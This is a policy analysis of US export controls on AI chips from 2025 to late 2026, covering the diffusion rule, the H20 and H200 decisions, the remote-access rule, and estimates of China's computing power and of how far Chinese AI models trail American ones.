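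China could still get a good deal of computing power. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad to run models or to train smaller ones, and BIS said it would prohibit renting for inference only if it did the same inside the United States. China could also buy any number of H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, without a licence. About 334,000 H20s have the same total TPP as the national limit for a middle-group country. A company in Lisbon could therefore face a quota that did not apply to a company in Shanghai ordering H20s. The comparison is a little unfair because an H100 is much better for training, but the difference in treatment is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed mainly at China.

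In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also promised large clusters and advanced models to companies and countries willing to accept its security measures. The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours promoting American AI abroad, saw approved status as a way to draw middle-group companies away from Chinese suppliers. The rule also made buying chips easier for some countries. Since October 2023, buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for even one H100, but they could now place small orders without one.

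BIS also claimed that if the best models and largest clusters spread in stages, officials would understand the risks of each generation before it was everywhere. This resembles the argument that a lead gives time for safety. Staggering the spread could help if, say, testers found that a new model was good at designing pathogens while its weights were still in only a few well-guarded buildings. But the delay applied only to exports, and American companies could keep training and releasing models as fast as before.

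BIS was also more open about its reasons than in 2022, when it gave only military and human-rights grounds. It now quoted Congress on the need for American technological leadership and listed leadership in AI as one of three ways the technology's spread affects national security. Sullivan's goal had become part of the published case for an export control. However, BIS also cited leadership as a reason to limit the controls, because American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

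In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem. The answer depended largely on how much buyers wanted American chips and whether they could get alternatives.

### Nvidia, Oracle and the excluded allies

Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, attacked the rule the day it came out, arguing that it would restrict technology already found in gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The gaming argument is weak, because BIS had exempted gaming chips. The competitiveness argument is stronger, though in early 2025 Nvidia had more orders than it could fill. While that lasted, the limits would change where its chips went more than how many it sold.

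According to CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it above the 7% limit. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice-president, published three increasingly angry blog posts between December and February. The percentages favoured the largest firms. The site of 40,000 chips in the example above is too big for a company with 400,000 elsewhere, but a company with 1.7 million could put 119,000 in Malaysia.

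Defenders answered that the percentages would hardly affect most companies. SemiAnalysis found that the United States already had more than half the world's AI data-centre capacity, and more than three-quarters when combined with the partner countries. But this average does not help a company that had built its strategy on Malaysia. The rule also put pressure on local owners. CSIS thought that a Malaysian developer with large loans and empty buildings could not wait for national approval, and would lease to an American cloud company that already had universal status. Officials could regard this as a success because it would leave more of the world's computing power with companies they had checked, but the developer would see a rule written for its competitors.

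The list of partners offended several allies. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, and on the day of the announcement the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in the same group as Yemen, although they had been among the strongest supporters of American policy on Russia. CSIS suspects that the United States doubted their ability to enforce export controls, or thought chips might leak through them. BIS published its general criteria but did not explain how any particular ally had failed them, so governments that wanted to become partners did not know what to fix.

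CSIS argues that the limit matters even if most of these countries had no plans for 50,000 AI chips, because telling a country that it may not compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win. India did have such plans. Its richest man, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a 3,000-megawatt data centre that would probably need Nvidia's newest chips.

The limit would also cover fewer chips each year as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s correspond to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of the later GB300s. The computing power a country could have would stay the same, since BIS measured the limit in TPP, but the comparison shows how fast the frontier was advancing. In 2025 OpenAI alone had 34 times the computing power allocated to a middle-group country over three years.

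### Would buyers turn to China?

Many critics expected the rule to push customers toward China. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Strategy* calls the rule a "well-intended defensive policy" that was already out of date. It argues that Chinese companies were offering cheap, unrestricted AI to countries frustrated by American policy, and that these products would be hard to displace once they had spread.

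In early 2025, a Malaysian or Saudi company that refused American terms would have had few Chinese AI chips to buy instead. CSIS put Huawei one or two generations behind Nvidia and credited its Ascend 910B with 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million better ones in the United States alone. China would probably keep nearly all of its chips for domestic use.

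But a data centre built on one company's chips and software can last for many years, and CSIS warned that China might close much of the gap in the medium to long term. Its main prediction was that middle-group countries, instead of joining China as was usually predicted, might develop simpler chips of their own, pool their allocations and rely on open models, so that no foreign government could cut them off. China itself had started to replace American technology after the measures against Huawei and ZTE. The comparison is imperfect because those measures cut Chinese companies off, while middle-group countries would still get tens of thousands of chips. Most of these countries also have much less money and engineering talent than China.

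The answer about chips doesn't work for models. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that came close to the best American models on several tests. Any country could download it, and running it took far fewer chips than training it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS in a public comment that American success in AI depended on spreading models worldwide, because developers learn from how people use them. BIS could reply that it had left open models and online access to closed ones unrestricted. That covers most ordinary customers, but not a bank or ministry that wants to run a frontier model on its own machines and could get one only from a Chinese developer.

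Even people who liked the rule's aims found its complexity a problem, and CNAS reported that partner countries were concerned about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reported receiving 67 public comments by the end of the comment period in May. Some critics wanted to replace the groups and limits with separate agreements with each country, so that the United States could ask for something in return for chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) answered that the government did not have enough staff for dozens of negotiations and thousands of licences. It expected either lopsided deals that gave away valuable technology or a backlog that unintentionally stopped exports. CNAS added that a pause in the controls would let buyers stockpile chips.

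The best argument for the rule is probably that a published limit, though it can be unfair to Poland or India, is known to every buyer, and no government has to bargain with the president for it. Washington could have kept the system and met much of the allies' complaint by adding more of them to the partner list or, as CSIS recommended, raising the limits every year. CSIS thought Trump would probably keep and expand the rule, partly because it would give him leverage over countries that wanted more chips.

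## Reversal and partial return under Trump, 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, and by the end of that year Trump had agreed to let China buy a chip almost seven times as fast as the H20. But he kept most of Biden's controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory. In November 2026 his administration went further than Biden had in one respect, by restricting the AI chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

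### The H20 ban and its reversal

Trump began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which cut off the best AI chip that Chinese companies could still buy freely. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell.

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration then negotiated with individual governments, as some critics of the rule had suggested. In November 2025, for example, it allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By CSIS's conversion, each approval was for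 more than two and a half times the diffusion rule's basic limit for a whole country through 2027.

BIS had stopped enforcing the rule but had not repealed it. In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still showed the percentage limits on where cloud companies could put their chips. It was also unclear how much of the older rules still applied, including the 2023 requirement for a licence to sell AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

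The H20 ban lasted three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to negotiations over rare earths, whose export China had restricted that spring. He also called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. The link to rare earths treated a security control as something to trade, while his argument about the chip's rank and Chinese developers was close to the sliding scale.

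Nine days after Nvidia announced the reversal, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It called "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced AI computing power a matter of national security. It also recommended exploring ways to verify where chips are, and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. That policy of denial is consistent with selling the H20 only if the H20 does not count as advanced, which was truer for training models than for running them.

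In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. But Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold very few of the chips.

Minerals gave Beijing considerable leverage in the autumn of 2025. In September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, to make the list harder to evade through subsidiaries. In October, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce under which the United States suspended the ownership rule, and China suspended its new controls and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

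### The H200 and the 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and AMD could sell its MI325X there, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision on 15 January.

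Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip could qualify if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, whereas in 2022 it had set its limit just below a particular chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far over the new limit.

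The exporter also had to show that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out;
- sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity that American customers needed;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American customers;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, with a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
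- an independent American laboratory would test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

The last condition let the government collect the money. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, and BIS kept a presumption of denial for shipments to China from outside the United States. An H200 therefore had to enter the United States for testing, and the importer paid a 25% tariff on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips had to pass through the United States first.

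BIS cited a need to maintain American "technological superiority", but it sought much less than the largest possible lead. It set conditions to ensure that China's advanced computing did not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which would still allow China to match the United States. The limit of half the American shipments was stricter, but it applied to each chip model separately and did not count the chips China made itself.

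When Trump made his announcement, the H200 was one Nvidia generation behind, with 44% of the processing speed of a B200. For a while, the United States was therefore selling China roughly what the old sliding scale would have allowed. But BIS had again set a fixed limit with no schedule for raising it, and by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind, with Rubin almost nine times as fast as the H200.

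### How many H200s China received

It was much easier to get licences for H200 sales to China than to get the chips delivered. Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor as head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet on 14 July 2026 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers now had licences but deliveries were negligible.

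Beijing was a large part of the reason, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and imposed its own approval process on imports. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. James thought the approvals came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

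Sales picked up after that. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $35,000, that is about 70,000 to 95,000 chips. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since the $2.4 billion may include other equipment. ByteDance and Tencent alone had licences for up to 200,000 chips.

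On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and had left such sales out of its forecast. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia ended the sales by its own decision and could resume them, because the government had not withdrawn its permission.

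### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

All this time, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. This gap was much older than the chip controls. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

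The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. If the data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

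The threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

A Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s would need a licence to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, because those chips total 31.7 million TPP. It would not need one to rent out only 700, which total 11.1 million. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total 2.7 times the limit. It takes 758 H100s to reach the limit, and at the usual efficiency they would need more than ten years to do the 10^26 operations that Biden's officials associated with the most powerful models. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. About 85 Rubin chips are enough, which is little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

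An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, those networked to share work and data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company may still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. The lack of a connection is a serious limitation for training a large model but matters less for serving users, because each site can serve different users.

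BIS reviews licence applications for renting above the threshold case by case rather than banning it outright. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. That is understandable, since operators had relied on the bureau's own advice.

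Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt because BIS argued that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption helps companies such as ByteDance. But the chips that recommend videos can also train a language model, so somebody has to check how the customer uses them. The rule also concerns data centres abroad, and does not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, where no hardware is exported.

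BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones and justified it mostly on military and intelligence grounds, including cyber-espionage and weapons design. It also wrote that the control would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. Nothing in the October 2022 rule stated the aim of denying compute as directly. BIS used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout because Trump had ordered agencies to adopt that term.

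### Five countries, the foundries and the end of the diffusion rule

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without individual licences, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. The separate limit of 12 million TPP still applies if the American company's tenants are Chinese.

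BIS warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status in the export control system. Biden's officials had mostly offered governments larger allowances in return for their help.

The third part concerns foundries. The administration had kept Biden's January 2025 rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had extended one of that rule's deadlines in April. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is based in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have a powerful chip made abroad by misdescribing it, which seems to be how TSMC's dies reached Huawei.

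BIS removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, including the licence requirement for model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as well as an exception for chips passing through factories.

| Subject | Diffusion rule (January 2025) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where AI chips need a licence | All, with exceptions for most buyers | Those covered since 2023, plus five more |
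| Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries | Licence, normally refused | The same |
| National limits | About 50,000 H100s over three years for most countries | None |
| American cloud companies | At most 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country | No percentage; reports on chips sent to the five countries |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Approved operators could not train the largest models for them; most other renting allowed | Licence above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
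| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations | None |
| Foundries | A presumption against advanced chips, in a separate rule | The same presumption, with fewer ways to overcome it |
| Enforcement | Never enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The November rule is stricter than Biden's on China and looser on most other countries. Poland, India and Switzerland no longer have quotas. The new rule also restricts renting computing power for inference abroad, though not in the United States, a step Biden's officials had declined to take. The five named countries are worse off in some ways. For example, a Malaysian university could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence under the diffusion rule, but now it probably needs one for even a small cluster.

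The government also gave up, without replacing them, the security standards that data centres had to meet to qualify for large numbers of chips and the control on exporting model weights. A limit on renting chips will not help much if someone steals a frontier model from a foreign data centre. BIS has concentrated on the danger of Chinese companies training and running models on American chips, and left it to other policies to prevent the theft of American models.

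### Megaspeed, and the Treasury's rule

Much of the pressure for the new rule came from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Megaspeed had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Some of the chips may have gone to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them remotely, the rental was probably lawful at the time, provided no Chinese company controlled Megaspeed. Investigators therefore needed to know where the chips were, who used them and who controlled Megaspeed.

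According to reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others wanted it to act. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the case had become public.

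By then the Treasury had taken over part of the Commerce Department's work, an episode Rhodium Group calls "Bessent's Commerce coup". *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote-access rule, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

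The positions of Commerce and the Treasury overlapped. Commerce officials had themselves been finalising a rule on remote access, partly to answer their critics, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The Treasury did not always favour tighter controls, since Bessent also led the trade talks with China, in which chips and minerals were up for negotiation. The two departments seem to have differed most over how quickly to act and how far to accommodate Nvidia. But companies cannot reliably predict policy a year ahead when one department speeds up licences for H200s while another drafts limits on renting them.

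### The Shenzhen summit

The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year. In September they had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Shenzhen meeting was also friendly, and the Chinese account mentions a promise of more cooperation on AI. But they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

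China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States did not settle the matter. An obvious one was to let the suspension of its mineral ban expire later in November. The two governments also had until 10 January 2027 to extend the trade truce. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing saw divisions within the administration behind the latest controls. This gave Xi a reason to deal with Trump personally. Bessent and Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped to draft the controls, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

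China had obtained reversals in July 2025 and that autumn, so it could hope for another. On 2 December 2026 Rhodium Group thought the most likely outcome was a muddled path between selling to China and enforcing strict controls. It expected fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep Trump from committing to either.

### What Congress could make permanent

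Trump could reverse so much because the controls rested almost entirely on regulations. Congress had given the president broad power to restrict exports but had not required him to restrict AI chips. Sullivan, who The Verge reported was furious about the rollback, admitted that he had never planned for one. The Biden administration could have guarded against a reversal by asking Congress to write the main limits into law. That would have been slow, and officials would have lost some of the freedom they used in 2023 and 2024 to revise the limits.

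Members of both parties in Congress have since tried to strengthen the chip controls through legislation. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to chips without tying it to an export. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. A third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. Supporters of these bills want to protect the controls from a president who would rather trade them away, and to catch companies that divert chips.

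Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional scrutiny of how the administration has handled chip diversion. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and if Trump vetoes it, Congress will need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Until such a bill becomes law, he can withdraw the November rule as easily as he withdrew Biden's.

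## What the controls did to China's computing power and AI models

By late 2026 the United States had roughly six to nine times as much AI computing power as China, and the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about half a year. The gap in computing power is much larger in absolute terms than when Sullivan spoke in 2022, but the gap in models has not clearly grown. The controls' contribution to either gap is harder to determine, because nobody can observe what China would have bought and built without them.

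### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies have obtained by every known route. It converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague independently reached almost the same figure by estimating the compute that China's models would need for training and for serving users.

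| How Chinese companies got the chips | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Renting them abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Buying Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Buying foreign chips legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

This is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Chinese designs made up less than a third of China's total, so most of its computing power still came from the American chips that the policy was meant to withhold.

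Nvidia's redesigned chips make up much of the legal share. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS stopped the sales, and later almost 1.5 million H20s. The H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit is based on arithmetic speed and doesn't include the fast memory that makes the H20 good at running models.

The smuggling figures are much less certain. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran 200,000 simulations, each picking the unknown quantities at random from plausible ranges, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, and the discovery of other cases could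 raise it again. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, since Nvidia will not service them.

Renting is the largest item, and includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post article, gives a similar figure of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came a few weeks before the November 2026 rule on renting, which may prevent some of the growth. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use such distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. But the chips in a training run mostly need to exchange data with one another, which they can do as quickly in Johor as in Beijing. China's restrictions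 on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### The ratio between the two countries

Estimates of the American advantage in compute differ somewhat. Rhodium Group starts from a ratio of about six to one between compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, gives roughly seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, uses nine to one.

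The gap between China and the United States is much smaller when measured in electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15. The new figure covers data centres of every kind, including many that do ordinary computing rather than AI, and Chinese AI chips generally do less computing for the same power. China seems to be much shorter of good chips than of buildings and electricity.

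The difference is largest at single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to measure the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much computing hardware it can hold. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running.

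Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and installation, to estimate that Horinger probably contains 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the Chinese-designed chips in ChinaTalk's count. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

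Before the first controls in 2022, China had bought A100s worth about 62,000 H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's estimate. It now has about 45 times as much computing power, so the controls did not stop its growth. But American companies added far more, and the difference between the two countries is now many millions of H100-equivalents. It is less certain whether the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has grown since 2022, because there is no equally careful count from that year. The ratio was probably still rising at the end of 2026, since Nvidia was making many more chips than Huawei.

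### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as fast on average. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% under the assumptions most favorable to Huawei.

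The newest Ascend chip, the 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC's manufacturing limits are a large part of the reason. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes with DUV machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade.

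Huawei compensates by linking more chips. One system due at the end of 2026 connects 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Data may have to pass through several shared links to cross such a large system, so the system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the software does this.

In 2026, though, the tightest limit was high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out where Huawei would get memory for each type of chip.

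| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the control of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its entire Chinese supply that year would cost more than $40 billion and raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

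CXMT is projected to expand from 5,000 silicon wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, Huawei's slower processors would limit it almost as much as the shortage of memory. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12–18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a chip is running a model for users, so the figures based on arithmetic understate how well Huawei's chips can run the models China already has.

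### How many months behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first scored as well. The lag has stayed between four and fourteen months, and every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American.

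The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The answers to two of the benchmarks were unpublished, so developers could not have trained a model on them. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at three to six months. The two estimates differ by only a few months, even though DeepSeek has a reason to understate the gap and CAISI might have a reason to overstate it.

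The estimates above measure how long ago an American company reached the same level as a Chinese model, while Stanford University's 2026 AI Index measures how far apart the best models score on a test. According to Business Today (2026), the index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a few per cent can still take months to make up, particularly on a test where every good model scores highly.

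In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model, so this is weaker evidence than CAISI's tests, but K3 was clearly close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

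Together, the estimates show no clear growth in the model gap since 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may now be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research. If progress accelerated, even a constant lag in months would mean a growing difference in ability, because American models would improve more in each month. These tests cover only models that outsiders can use, so they miss any advantage American companies have in models they keep to themselves.

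China's AI models stayed only seven months behind America's even though China had a seventh of the computing power. Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025) that China would probably match American models that year, even though the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. He was a little too optimistic about Chinese models if Epoch AI's index is right, but correct that the gap in models could be small while the gap in compute stayed large.

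One reason is that several American companies split the country's computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research does not speed up in proportion. Parrack thinks the advantage might make it 1.9 times as fast, about the square root of 3.5. Chinese developers can also learn from published methods and train on the answers of American models (distillation), which is usually cheaper than making the advances first.

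A country also needs compute to use its models. Parrack points out that with nine times as much compute, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. The controls could therefore limit how widely Chinese companies and the Chinese army use AI, even if the gap in model quality stays the same.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became the most famous test of the controls in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American ones. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. Many investors had read that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for under $6 million and concluded that developers would need far fewer chips.

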